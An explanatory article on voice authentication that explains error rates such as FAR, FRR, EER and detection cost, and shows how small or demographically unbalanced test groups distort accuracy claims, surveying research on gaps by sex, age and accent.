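# Small and demographically unbalanced test groups in voice authentication: what accuracy claims they can support

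## How voice authentication works and how its errors are counted

Voice authentication checks a person's identity by their voice. Call centres use it to let customers into their accounts, and phones and smart speakers use it to recognise their owners. The technique behind it, speaker verification, tests whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. Speaker identification is a different task, in which a system searches many stored voices for a match.

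Every voice authentication system makes mistakes, and developers estimate how often by testing it on a group of people. The group may be small and may consist mostly of men or young adults. How much we can trust an accuracy figure from such a group depends first on what the testers counted.

### From speech to a decision

A user first enrols by recording some speech, from which the system builds a stored reference. When HMRC, the UK tax authority, introduced voice login on its helpline in 2017, callers enrolled by repeating "my voice is my password" up to five times, according to the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group's *Briefing note on the ethical issues arising from the public sector use* (2025) of voice recognition. On later calls they spoke the phrase again. Other systems are text-independent, meaning they work on whatever the speaker says. For its latest evaluation of research systems,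 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2024), supplied enrolment recordings that each contained about 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech.

A voice authentication system measures how the energy of speech is spread across frequencies from moment to moment. Comparing the sound waves directly would be of little use, because nobody says a phrase the same way twice. A neural network condenses the measurements into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train the network on recordings of many people until clips of the same speaker produce more similar embeddings than clips of different speakers. The network can then do the same for voices that were not in the training data. In *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025) trained some of their networks on YouTube speech from 111,284 speakers. One of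 their systems turns each recording into 256 numbers.

When someone later claims to be an enrolled user, the system computes an embedding *t* from the new recording and compares it with the embedding *e* in the stored reference. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two:

score = (*e* · *t*) / (‖*e*‖ × ‖*t*‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. Finally, the system accepts the claim if the score is above a threshold and rejects it if it is below (Toussaint Hutiri and Ding, 2022, *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*).

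A password check has no such step, because the typed password either matches the stored one or does not. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, draws this contrast in *How do we process biometric data fairly?* and concludes that an acceptance reflects a degree of confidence about who is speaking, not an objective fact.

### The error rates

Testers run two sorts of comparison. In a genuine trial they compare a recording with the same person's stored reference, and in an impostor trial with somebody else's. The current international vocabulary, which the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) reproduces for the certification of login products, prefers "mated" and "non-mated" trials, since "genuine" seemed to imply something about the speaker's intentions. Each sort of trial has its own error:

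- False reject rate (FRR) = genuine trials refused ÷ all genuine trials
- False accept rate (FAR) = impostor trials accepted ÷ all impostor trials

The two kinds of error harm different people. A false acceptance lets a stranger into someone's account, while a false rejection shuts out the owner. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group adds that false rejections may shut out whole groups of people if the errors are concentrated among them.

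Many sources write "false non-match rate" or "false negative rate" for the FRR and "false match rate" or "false positive rate" for the FAR. Strictly, the match rates refer to a single comparison, while FAR and FRR refer to a complete attempt to log in. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, describe a system that allows three tries. It rejects a genuine user only if all three fail and accepts an impostor if any one succeeds, so its FRR is lower than its false non-match rate and its FAR is higher than its false match rate. The FRR also counts recordings that the system cannot process. If a system allows one try, cannot process 2% of recordings and wrongly rejects 3% of the rest, its FRR is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4.9%. The two sets of rates are equal when every recording is usable and each attempt involves one comparison.

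The failure-to-enrol rate is the share of people for whom the system cannot create a usable reference. These people make no genuine attempts, so the FRR excludes them, and a system that turned away every difficult voice at enrolment could show a very low FRR. Mansfield and Wayman therefore require testers to report the failure-to-enrol rate separately.

Changing the threshold moves FAR and FRR in opposite directions. In a made-up example, ten genuine trials give the scores 0.48, 0.57, 0.62, 0.66, 0.69, 0.71, 0.74, 0.77, 0.80 and 0.84, and ten impostor trials give 0.08, 0.14, 0.19, 0.23, 0.28, 0.33, 0.37, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.60.

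| Threshold | Genuine scores refused | FRR | Impostor scores accepted | FAR | Detection cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | none | 0% | 0.44, 0.52, 0.60 | 30% | 29.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 10% | 0.52, 0.60 | 20% | 19.9 |
| 0.55 | 0.48 | 10% | 0.60 | 10% | 10.0 |
| 0.61 | 0.48, 0.57 | 20% | none | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.48, 0.57, 0.62, 0.66, 0.69 | 50% | none | 0% | 0.5 |

At a threshold of 0.55 the two rates are equal, and their common value, 10%, is the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a system's accuracy in one number. But an operator may have no reason to choose the threshold where the rates are equal. A bank worried about fraud would set a higher threshold and tolerate more refusals.

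The last column of the table shows the detection cost, a measure that takes such preferences into account. The detection cost function weights each error by how much it matters and by how often the occasion for it arises:

cost = C(miss) × P × FRR + C(false alarm) × (1 − P) × FAR

Here *P* is the assumed probability that the speaker is the person claimed, and the two *C*s are the costs of a false rejection and a false acceptance. NIST sets both costs at 1, averages the results for two values of *P*, 0.01 and 0.005, and then divides by the cost of refusing everybody. With *P* at 0.01 the formula reduces to FRR + 99 × FAR, which gives the figures in the table. Refusing everybody scores 1, so by this measure the system is ten times worse than refusing everybody at its equal-error threshold and five times better at a threshold of 0.61.

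NIST also distinguishes the actual cost from the minimum cost. The actual cost uses a threshold calculated from the chosen costs and probabilities before anyone sees the results, while the minimum cost uses whichever threshold gives the lowest cost on those results. The minimum is never higher than the actual cost, so it tends to make a system look better. An EER has the same weakness, because the tester finds its threshold from the test scores, but a working system has to fix its threshold in advance.

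### Why "99% accurate" is incomplete

Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all decisions that are right, does not show which kind of error occurred. In the table, the thresholds 0.55 and 0.61 each give 18 correct decisions out of 20, so the system is "90% accurate" at both, even though it admits an impostor at only one of them. The ratio of genuine to impostor trials also distorts the figure. If a tester runs 99 impostor trials for every genuine one, a system that refuses everybody is 99% accurate. "99%" might also mean an FRR of 1% at some unstated FAR, or an EER of 1%. To be useful, an accuracy claim must give both FAR and FRR at the same threshold, as the FIDO Alliance requires of laboratories.

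The FAR also depends on the kind of impostor tested. *Text-dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) Challenge 2024* (2024) lists four types of trial for a passphrase system: the right speaker with the right phrase, the right speaker with the wrong phrase, an impostor with the right phrase, and an impostor with the wrong phrase. Impostors who do not know the phrase are presumably much easier to stop, so a tester who includes many of them will report a lower FAR. NIST leaves out all trials that compare a man with a woman, and Mansfield and Wayman suggest that testers of speaker recognition may wish to do the same.

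Error rates also depend on the speakers and the recordings. Barahona and colleagues tested one publicly available network on clips of celebrities from online video and found an EER of 0.76%. On NIST's 2024 material, telephone and video speech in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English, the EER was 8.06%, more than ten times as high, even after further training on telephone speech. The languages, recording channel and clip length all differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the speakers alone. The ranking of systems also changed. A second network, which the team had trained on speech degraded to telephone quality, did worse than the first on the celebrity clips (2.42%) but better on the NIST material (7.59%). Error rates can also differ between groups of speakers within one test, such as women and men. In *How does the accuracy principle apply to biometric data?*, the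 ICO accordingly ties statistical accuracy to how well a system performs "in given conditions".

### Stored recordings, staged tests and systems in use

Mansfield and Wayman distinguish three kinds of test by where the speech comes from. A technology evaluation runs software on a fixed collection of stored recordings. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, in which 11 teams from 26 sites took part. Because the recordings never change, anyone who has them can repeat the test and compare systems on equal terms. But the test leaves out the product's microphone, its spoken instructions and the user's reactions to them, so it may be a poor guide to how the complete product performs.

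In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system in a setting that imitates the intended one. They should resemble the target population, meaning the people who will eventually use the system. They should also return some time after enrolling, because errors rise as the stored voice references age. Tests that record both sessions on one afternoon miss this rise. Relying on volunteers also skews the sample, because the people who most dislike the technology are unlikely to take part.

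An operational evaluation measures a system in everyday use by its own users, so the results reflect everyday difficulties. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) lists background noise, poor connections, illness, stress and fatigue among the factors that increase false rejections. However, nobody can be sure who was speaking. A refused call may be a false rejection or an impostor whom the system rightly stopped, and evaluators often cannot tell which from the log. Other teams also cannot reproduce the conditions. Operational results are therefore the hardest to check, although they are the closest to what a buyer wants to know. The ICO advises organisations to find out whether a published figure comes from a laboratory or from real use similar to their own.

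### What ordinary impostor trials leave out

To produce impostor trials, testers usually take volunteers' ordinary recordings and compare each one, by computer, with everyone else's reference. With *N* recordings and *T* references from the same group, this full cross-comparison yields *N* × (*T* − 1) impostor trials with almost no extra work. Mansfield and Wayman call such attempts "zero-effort", meaning that the speakers use their natural voices and don't try to sound like the target. They also exclude genetically identical people from the false match rate, although the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group notes that twins have fooled voice recognition systems.

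A FAR from zero-effort trials therefore measures how often the system mistakes one person's ordinary voice for another's. It does not measure how often the system accepts mimicry or cloned speech, which software generates from samples of the target's voice. The FIDO Alliance warns of this limitation in its definition of the FAR, and NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cite it as a reason to restrict the use of biometrics.

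A voice authentication system can have a very low FAR and still accept a large share of cloned voices at the same threshold. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a research verifier for a FAR of 0.01%, or one false acceptance in 10,000 ordinary impostor trials. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The verifier accepted 43% of the clones from one program, 56% from another and 83% from the third. These percentages are for one verifier and would differ for a product with a separate detector for synthetic speech.

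### The 20-person example

In an invented example, sixteen men and four women, aged 20 to 32, take part in a test of a voice authentication system. All of them enrol successfully, and each then makes 10 genuine attempts, which gives 200 genuine trials. The testers also compare every attempt with the references of the 19 other participants, which gives 200 × 19 = 3,800 zero-effort impostor trials.

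The system wrongly refuses 4 of the 200 genuine attempts, and all 4 come from the same woman. It accepts none of the 3,800 impostor trials. The FRR in the test is 2% (4 ÷ 200), and the FAR is 0% (0 ÷ 3,800). The study's imaginary authors report "98% acceptance of genuine users and 0% false acceptance".

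## How the mix of participants changes the measured error

If the testers in the 20-person example had recruited ten men and ten women instead of sixteen men and four women, the measured error rates could easily have been different, even with the same system and threshold. A speaker's sex, age and accent can all affect the scores, so the overall error rate depends on who takes part. The FAR also depends on which participants the testers compare with each other.

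### Why scores differ between groups

The vocal folds set the pitch of a voice, and the size and shape of the throat and mouth determine its formants, the frequencies at which the vocal tract resonates. Men usually have longer vocal folds and a longer vocal tract than women, so their pitch and formants tend to be lower. *Improving Fairness in Speaker Verification via Group-Adapted Fusion Network* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) plotted 10,000 embeddings on a plane, and recordings of men and women tended to fall into separate regions.

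Pitch and resonance also help to tell one woman from another, so Qu, Todisco and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fair-Gate* that removing all trace of sex from the embeddings may also remove information about identity. They also describe a problem called shortcut learning. Developers often train a network by making it pick the right speaker out of thousands. The network can narrow the choice by detecting whether the voice is a man's or a woman's, but that cue is useless when one woman tries to get into another woman's account. They argue that relying on this shortcut can shift men's and women's scores by different amounts.

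Children have short vocal tracts and high voices, so a network trained on adults may handle them badly. Adult voices also keep changing with age, so stored references go out of date. *VoxKnesset* (2026), which uses Hebrew parliamentary speeches to follow speakers for up to 15 years, reports that the EER more than doubled over a 15-year gap between recordings, even for the strongest network, although changes in recording conditions may explain part of the rise. In *VoxAging*, Ai, Bao and colleagues (2025) collected weekly recordings of 293 people over periods of up to 17 years and also found that ageing harms verification. The participants in the 20-person example are all between 20 and 32, so their results contain no information about older users.

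Speakers with the same accent share habits of pronunciation, which makes them easier to confuse. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that accents rare in the training data damage a system's calibration far more than its ability to discriminate. The system may still score most genuine attempts above most impostor attempts, but both sets of scores shift, so a threshold chosen on other speakers is no longer suitable.

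### One threshold for everyone

Most systems apply one threshold to all users. Jain and Wang (2021), in *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive Thresholding*, measured the effect of this on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. They compared men only with men and women only with women, aiming for a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 1%. Men reached that rate at a threshold of about 0.30 and women at about 0.34.

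An operator who tuned the threshold on men alone would choose 0.30 and leave women with a FAR above 1%. Tuning on a mixed group would give a threshold between 0.30 and 0.34, closer to 0.30 the more men the group included. Choosing 0.34 would keep the FAR at or below 1% for both sexes but raise the FRR for men from 1.3% to 2.3%. Jain and Wang's test had 25 men and 15 women. When they repeated it with 15 of each and equal numbers of comparisons, the two thresholds stayed the same.

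The differences were much larger among 100 schoolchildren, whose voices were not in the network's training data. A FAR of 10% required a threshold of 0.52 for grades 1 to 5, 0.38 for grades 6 and 7, and 0.23 for grades 8 to 10. Applying 0.52 to everyone raised the FRR from 38% to 75% for grades 6 and 7, and from 8% to 83% for grades 8 to 10. Jain and Wang propose a separate threshold for each group, which requires the operator to know or guess the user's age or sex.

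Comparing EERs can hide differences between groups, because testers normally calculate each group's EER at that group's own best threshold. Two groups with equal EERs can still have different error rates at the threshold they share, as Qu and colleagues point out. The size of the difference also depends on the threshold. In *Fair Voice Biometrics*, Fenu, Marras and colleagues (2021) calculated the gaps between men and women, and between people under and over 40, across the whole range of thresholds. In almost all their settings, the gaps peaked near the thresholds that give equal error rates or a FAR of 1%, the thresholds researchers most often report.

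### Unbalanced training data

Unlike an unbalanced test group, which affects only the measurement of a finished system, an unbalanced training set changes the system itself. To isolate the effect of training, Shen and colleagues built five training sets of 2,500 speakers each from VoxCeleb2, a larger collection of the same kind. The ratios of women to men were 9:1, 4:1, 1:1, 1:4 and 1:9. They tested the network trained on each set with the same 750,000 trials: 150,000 genuine trials for each sex, and 150,000 impostor trials each for pairs of women, pairs of men and mixed pairs.

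When the training set had nine women for every man, the smaller of two standard networks had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.52% for women and 7.22% for men. With nine men for every woman, men had the lower EER by a similar margin. Balanced training reduced the gap to less than 0.35 percentage points. The overall EER also rose as the training set became more unbalanced, although the amount of speech hardly changed. A network four times as large improved the error rates by only about 5%.

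Shen and colleagues then combined three networks, one for all speakers and one adapted to each sex. After training at 9:1, the combination had an EER of 3.12% for women and 5.88% for men. Its overall EER was 5.84%, almost as high as the men's and well above the 4.50% average of the two groups. The overall EER comes from a single threshold for all speakers, so it need not equal that average, and here the threshold presumably suited neither group well.

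Underrepresenting a group in the training data is thus enough to produce a large gap, but balancing the data does not always close the gap. Jain and Wang retrained their network on 2,858 men and 2,858 women, and the thresholds for a 1% FAR still differed, at 0.31 for men and 0.34 for women. *Towards Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (2022) likewise attributes the differences between the sexes only partly to imbalance.

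Using volunteers' recordings in English, Fenu and colleagues trained three types of network on an unbalanced set of speakers and on a balanced one. The unbalanced set had 6,146 speakers, about 80% of them men. The balanced set had 620, with 155 from each combination of sex and age group (under 40, or 40 and over). They tested the networks on 100 other people, 25 from each combination. Balancing narrowed most of the gaps between men and women, but in two of the three types the gap in FAR did not shrink at the 1% setting. The results for age were less consistent. Accuracy hardly fell, although the balanced set had about a tenth as many speakers. For one type of network, the EER on same-sex comparisons was 11% with either training set.

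The amount of speech needed from the scarcer group probably depends on the task. *Don't speak too fast* (2021) varied the sex ratio in the unlabelled speech that networks learn from before developers train them for a particular task. Accuracy at identifying women fell rapidly as the share of male voices rose, and accuracy at identifying men fell in the same way as the share of female voices rose. Adding a small amount of speech from the missing sex restored most of the lost accuracy. By contrast, the gap was still wide in Shen and colleagues' experiment, where the scarcer sex made up 10% of the speakers.

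### How the mix weights the false reject rate

Testers rarely control the training data, but they do choose the participants. At a fixed threshold, the overall FRR is a weighted average of the group rates:

overall FRR = women's share of attempts × women's FRR + men's share of attempts × men's FRR

In the 20-person example, the system refuses women in 4 of 40 attempts (10%) and men in 0 of 160. Women make a fifth of the attempts, so the overall false rejection rate (FRR) is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0% = 2%. If the group rates are exactly as measured, the overall FRR would be 0.5 × 10% = 5% for a customer base that is half women, and 8% for one that is 80% women. With the same system and threshold, the study's "98% acceptance" would therefore become 95% or 92%.

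This calculation shows how the weighting works, but it doesn't establish that the women's true rate is 10%, because all four refusals come from one woman. Without her, the women's measured rate would be 0 in 30, and the overall FRR would be zero for any mix of customers.

Each group's weight in the overall error rate depends on its share of the attempts, which can differ a good deal from its share of the people. The original VoxCeleb1 test list covers 40 celebrities whose names begin with E. According to Toussaint Hutiri and Ding, women are 38% of these speakers but speak only 29.5% of the recordings. By Jain and Wang's counts, women account for only 24% (7,036 of 29,612) of the comparisons in which both recordings come from speakers of the same sex. An error rate measured on that list therefore reflects men's results more than the headcount suggests.

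### How the mix changes the impostor pairs

The FAR depends on pairs of people. A group of *m* men and *w* women contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs of men, *w*(*w* − 1)/2 pairs of women and *m* × *w* mixed pairs. The 20-person example has 190 pairs, of which 120 are pairs of men, 6 are pairs of women and 64 are mixed. Each pair yields 20 impostor trials, ten in each direction. Only 120 of the 3,800 impostor trials therefore compare one woman with another, and the same four women supply all of them. The study's "0% false acceptance" is almost entirely a result about men trying to pass as other men, and about men and women trying to pass as each other.

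Recruiting ten men and ten women raises the number of female pairs from 6 to 45 and the number of mixed pairs from 64 to 100, more than half of the total. Mixed pairs are usually easy to tell apart, so a balanced group can make the overall FAR look better than a group of mostly one sex would. The last column of the table uses illustrative FARs of 1% for same-sex pairs and 0.1% for mixed pairs.

| Participants | Male pairs | Female pairs | Mixed pairs | Overall FAR |
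|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 men | 190 | 0 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 16 men, 4 women | 120 | 6 | 64 | 0.70% |
| 10 men, 10 women | 45 | 45 | 100 | 0.53% |

Reporting the false acceptance rate (FAR) separately for male, female and mixed pairs fixes this. The overall FAR would be a quarter lower in the balanced study, even though the system is the same in every row.

Published results suggest that the way impostors are paired with targets has a large effect on measured error. VoxCeleb1 has an extended list with randomly drawn impostors and a "hard" list on which impostors share the target's sex and nationality. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) compile results on both lists for a range of networks. The best network they tested themselves has an EER of 0.52% on the extended list and 1.06% on the hard list. Across all twelve results in their comparison, the EER on the hard list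 is 1.8 to 2.1 times that on the extended list. Nationality accounts for some of this difference, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of sex.

Accent has a similar influence. Wang, Wang and Gales (2019), in *Non-native Speaker Verification for Spoken Language Assessment*, studied impersonation in spoken English exams, with 8,318 candidates in the main test. The EER was 0.49% when impostors had to be the same sex as the target, and 0.71% when they also had to share the target's first language. In a subset with 200 speakers from each of six languages, other Polish speakers produced 77% of the false acceptances against Polish candidates, although they were about a sixth of the possible impostors. The figure was 93% for Thai and 45% for Spanish. A small study whose participants all have different accents has no pairs who share an accent and are therefore harder to tell apart, so it will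 probably underestimate the FAR at a bank whose customers mostly come from one region.

*Pay Attention to Hard Trials* (2022) argues that even in larger tests, full cross-comparison produces mostly easy impostor trials and distorts the measured trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections.

### Proportional samples, quotas and reweighting

Testers can recruit in proportion to the target population. If 70% of the customers are women, 14 of 20 participants should be women. The overall FRR then estimates the customers' FRR without adjustment, provided that everyone makes about the same number of attempts. Proportional recruitment suits a single overall claim but is poor for comparing groups, since only one participant in a group of 20 would have an accent shared by 5% of customers.

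Equal quotas give every group the same number of places, as in Fenu and colleagues' test with 25 people in each of four groups. They are better for finding out whether a system performs differently across groups, because each group's error rate is based on the same number of people. However, the overall error rate then describes a population with groups of equal size, which few customer bases have. NIST gets a similar effect by calculation. It divides the audio trials into eight classes, by the speaker's sex and by whether the two recordings match in source and in language, then calculates the detection cost for each class and averages the eight results. Men and women therefore count equally, however many trials each group contributes.

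Reweighting combines each group's error rate according to that group's share of the target population, as in the 5% figure above. It works well with equal quotas, because it turns the results of such a test into an overall rate for the real customers. It works badly as a way to correct a lopsided test. To represent a half-female population, each woman's attempts in the 20-person example must count 2.5 times and each man's 0.625 times, so one woman with unusually many errors can distort the result more. No weight can make up for a missing group, such as customers over 32.

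For the FAR, the weights apply to pairs. If half the customers are women and impostors choose their targets at random, a quarter of the impostor attempts will be between men, a quarter between women and half mixed. The six female pairs in the example, 3% of the total, would have to represent 25% of the attempts. Impostors may also not choose at random. Hutiri, Gorce and Ding (2022), in *Design Guidelines for Inclusive Speaker Verification Evaluation Datasets*, consider relatives and colleagues of the same sex the most likely intruders on a smart device, and they recommend a mix of easy and hard pairs that reflects the intended use. For such a device, the FAR for same-sex pairs is the relevant figure.

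Hutiri and colleagues also ask for the same number of comparisons for every speaker, and at least 500 impostor comparisons each. They found that when the number is low, the random choice of recordings affects the measured error. They built five versions of a test on the same 54 Canadians, each with 50 impostor comparisons per speaker and a different random selection of recordings. The minimum detection cost was 30% higher in the worst version than in the best.

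Quotas for single traits do not control how those traits combine. A group of 20 people can meet quotas of ten men, ten women, ten people under 40 and ten over 40 even if every woman is under 40 and every man is over 40. Testers could not then tell whether a difference in error between the men and the women came from sex or age.

### VoxAnon: the same systems on balanced and unbalanced tests

Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026), in *VoxAnon*, compared balanced and unbalanced tests of speech anonymisation, which alters a recording to conceal who is speaking. They used speaker verification to try to re-identify the speakers, so a high EER in their work means good privacy. In the fully balanced setting, EERs ran from 18% to 31% on anonymised speech, against 1.2% to 3.6% on the original recordings. These percentages do not carry over to a login system, but the results are evidence that the make-up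 of a test can change which group appears worst off.

The balanced test has 50 speakers to identify and 100 enrolled speakers, split equally or almost equally by sex, four age bands, four accents and three pitch levels. It balances each trait separately, not in combination. For the unbalanced test, Dufour and colleagues halved the number of men, people over 60, speakers with an Indian accent and people with high-pitched voices, and replaced them with speakers from the other groups. They also trained the attackers on both a balanced set and a random sample of 1,000 speakers. They tested each of the four attackers on the original speech and on three anonymisation methods, giving 16 combinations.

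With training on the random sample, which was mostly male, men were easier to recognise than women in 75% of combinations on the balanced test but harder in 69% on the unbalanced test. Balanced training removed most of the difference on the balanced test, where the split became 44% to 56%, but did not change the result on the unbalanced test. Indian-accented speakers were rarely the easiest or hardest group to recognise on the balanced test. On the unbalanced test, they were the easiest in 56% of combinations after training on the random sample and in 69% after balanced training. Some of these reversals may be due to individual voices, because the two tests contain partly different people and the unbalanced test has only about a dozen men to identify.

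Balancing did not help every group. With balanced training, people over 60 were the hardest age group to recognise in 44% of combinations on the balanced test, up from 38%. Differences between accents also persisted when the training and test data were both balanced. Speakers with a US accent were the easiest to re-identify in 10 of the 12 combinations that used anonymised speech.

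## What studies have found about sex, age and accent

Tests much larger than the 20-person example usually find that error rates differ between groups. Some studies find higher error rates for women and others for men, and the few results for age are inconsistent. The evidence on accent is more consistent, but much of it comes from one collection of recordings.

### Sex

In 2013 the Idiap Research Institute ran an evaluation of speaker recognition on mobile devices. All 12 submitted systems did worse for women than for men, and the error rate for women was 49% higher on average, according to Toussaint Hutiri and Ding. At that ratio, a system with a 10% error rate for men would have a rate of about 15% for women. Researchers at the time blamed the training data, which contained two men for every woman. The agreement among the 12 systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them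 were tested on the same speakers. The systems also predate the neural networks that have dominated the field since 2016.

Toussaint Hutiri and Ding checked whether the gap had survived the change of technology. They audited the VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge, a well-known competition that uses the VoxCeleb celebrity recordings. The organisers supply two ready-made networks, trained on 5,994 speakers, 61% of them men. The audit ran both on VoxCeleb1 and sorted the trials by the sex and nationality of the enrolled speaker. For each group it calculated:

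group ratio = group's detection cost ÷ overall detection cost

Both costs use the threshold that gives the lowest overall cost, so a ratio above 1 means the group does worse than average at a threshold chosen for everyone. Every group of women except Americans had a ratio above 1 when the larger network was tested on the "hard" list, which contains same-sex, same-nationality pairs from 1,190 speakers. The men's groups were mostly close to 1 or below it. The smaller network, which a developer might prefer for a phone, widened the gap between the sexes for British, American and Irish speakers, left it unchanged for Australians, Indians and Canadians, and narrowed it for Norwegians.

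Jin, Ju and colleagues reported the opposite in *Adversarial Reweighting for Speaker Verification Fairness* (2022). They trained a similar network on the same 5,994 speakers and also tested it on VoxCeleb1. Its EER was 1.39% for men, twice the 0.69% for women. They then changed the training to give more weight to the speakers the network handled worst, without using sex labels. The best version had an EER of 0.67% for women and 1.25% for men, so most of the gap remained.

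The choice of impostors may explain part of this contradiction. The proportions of women, Americans and Britons in Jin and colleagues' results match those of VoxCeleb1's extended list, where many impostors differ in sex from the target. Impostor choice cannot explain all of it, because Toussaint Hutiri and Ding saw the same broad trend on the extended list as on the hard one. In *As Biased as You Measure*, Hutiri, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested the larger of the two challenge networks on a list of more difficult VoxCeleb1 pairs and found almost no gap between women and men, with an EER of 3.76% for women and 3.58% for men.

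Results from other recordings are just as mixed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics*, compared 150 women with 150 men, matched by race, using phone recordings of people holding the vowel "aaah" for five to ten seconds. They tested identification, not verification, so the results give neither a FAR nor an FRR. All five of the openly available models they tested identified women more accurately than men, and the difference was statistically significant for three.

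Chen and colleagues also tested a commercial product, the March 2021 version of Microsoft Azure's speaker recognition service. It identified men correctly 73% of the time and women 58% of the time. The service could handle only 24 users at a time, so this result comes from 24 people. The significance tests compare five rounds of testing, each with different recordings of the same speakers, so they do not show how much the gap would change with different people. Because the test is five years old and used only 24 voices and a single vowel, a customer of a current product can learn little from it.

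More recent work has not settled which sex has the lower error rate either. Qu and colleagues, writing in March 2026, still describe differences between the sexes as a systematic problem. In long-term recordings of 293 people, Ai and colleagues found that men started with a lower EER, which rose from 3.54% to 4.09% over the years. They suggest that ageing affects women's results more. But in *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) compared 12 networks on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, and nine had a lower EER for women. The gap between the sexes was at most 1.1 percentage points in the seven networks trained specifically to tell speakers apart.

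| Study | Recordings | Systems | Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | VoxCeleb1 | One network | EER | 0.69% | 1.39% |
| Hutiri and colleagues | VoxCeleb1, harder pairs | One network | EER | 3.76% | 3.58% |
| Kamel and colleagues | Common Voice | Mean of 12 networks | EER | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Held vowel | Best open model | Wrong identifications | 8.0% | 9.3% |
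| Chen and colleagues | Held vowel | Microsoft Azure | Wrong identifications | 41.7% | 26.7% |

Background noise can also change which sex has the higher error rate. When Kamel and colleagues added moderately loud noise labelled as crosstalk (other people's voices), the average EER rose to 27.0% for women and 23.6% for men, reversing the order. With quieter background noise of another kind, men again did worse (14.7% against 13.1%). Each noisy condition had only 555 trials per sex, compared with 5,000 for clean speech, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The team also could not confirm that every result came from the network named on its label.

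For a call centre, the telephone line may matter as much as the network. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* cites evidence that telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, degrade women's speech more than men's. A test on clean recordings would miss any accuracy gap this causes. According to Kamel and colleagues, SVeritas, a 2025 benchmark by Baali and colleagues, covers codecs, noise and echo and breaks down its results by demographic group.

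Accuracy gaps between the sexes are therefore common, but women do not always get the worse results. The published gaps differ in both size and direction, so testers cannot estimate a system's accuracy for women by applying a standard adjustment to its results for men, and they need to test it on women.

### Age

Studies of age cover two separate questions, whether a system works less well for people of a certain age and whether it works less well as a person's stored reference gets older. A bank could have equal error rates for customers aged 30 and 70 on the day they enrol and still see errors rise faster for one group than the other afterwards.

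Results for adult age groups conflict. Ai and colleagues found that people under 30 started with a higher EER than people in their thirties and forties. Kamel and colleagues found the reverse on clean Common Voice speech, where the average EER was 11.1% for the youngest group, 13.4% for the middle group and 13.0% for the oldest. Fenu and colleagues also found gaps between people under and over 40 in a test of 100 volunteers.

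Kamel and colleagues found an EER of 10.8% for all ages together, lower than for any of the three age groups. This is probably because impostors in the age-group tests come from the same age group as the target, which makes them harder to reject. The people in the 20-person example are all in their twenties, so its FAR could likewise be higher than a mixed-age group's.

The effect of an ageing reference also varied with the speaker's age. Over the years of recording, the EER in Ai and colleagues' study rose by 1.50 percentage points for people in their thirties, 1.67 for people in their forties and 1.17 for people in their fifties, but by only 0.30 for people over 60. The small rise in the oldest group runs against the expectation that the oldest voices change most. This result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because the figures come from one network and at most 293 people divided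 among five age groups. *Speaker Verification Across Ages* (2023) warns that the effect of ageing may also depend on the speaker's sex, so a study needs enough men and women at each age to separate the two.

The largest differences by age are among children. Jain and Wang found that the youngest of their 100 schoolchildren needed a threshold more than twice as high as the oldest did to reach the same FAR. That result comes from one collection of children's speech. It is a strong reason to test children separately if they will use a system, but it provides little evidence about how a customer of 30 differs from one of 70.

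### Accent and nationality

Many studies that appear to compare accents actually compare nationalities. VoxCeleb1 uses each celebrity's citizenship, taken from Wikipedia, as a proxy for accent. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding, who had to use these labels in their audit, criticise them. People with the same citizenship can speak English with very different accents, and India alone has seven languages with more than 50 million native speakers each. Someone who moved abroad as a child may not have the accent that the label implies. A study may therefore find no gap between nationalities only because each group mixes several accents.

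Results by nationality are correspondingly unstable. The audit found that recognition was generally less accurate for speakers from outside the United States. But Jin and colleagues found a lower EER for British speakers (0.72%) than for Americans (1.09%), although Americans are the largest national group in the training data. Speakers of all other nationalities, grouped together despite their unrelated accents, had an EER of 1.22%. Results for the smallest groups are the least reliable, and Toussaint Hutiri and Ding describe their own error curves for Italian, German and Irish women as unreliable.

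In *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, Estevez and Ferrer (2022) studied accent directly by listening to speakers' recordings. They started with 35 VoxCeleb speakers from each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and India. For the last five, they removed people who sounded close to native English speakers. They also removed people who had grown up in more than one country and recordings that were noisy. Too few women remained in some groups, so they kept only men. The final set had 159 speakers, with 17 to 19 for each accent.

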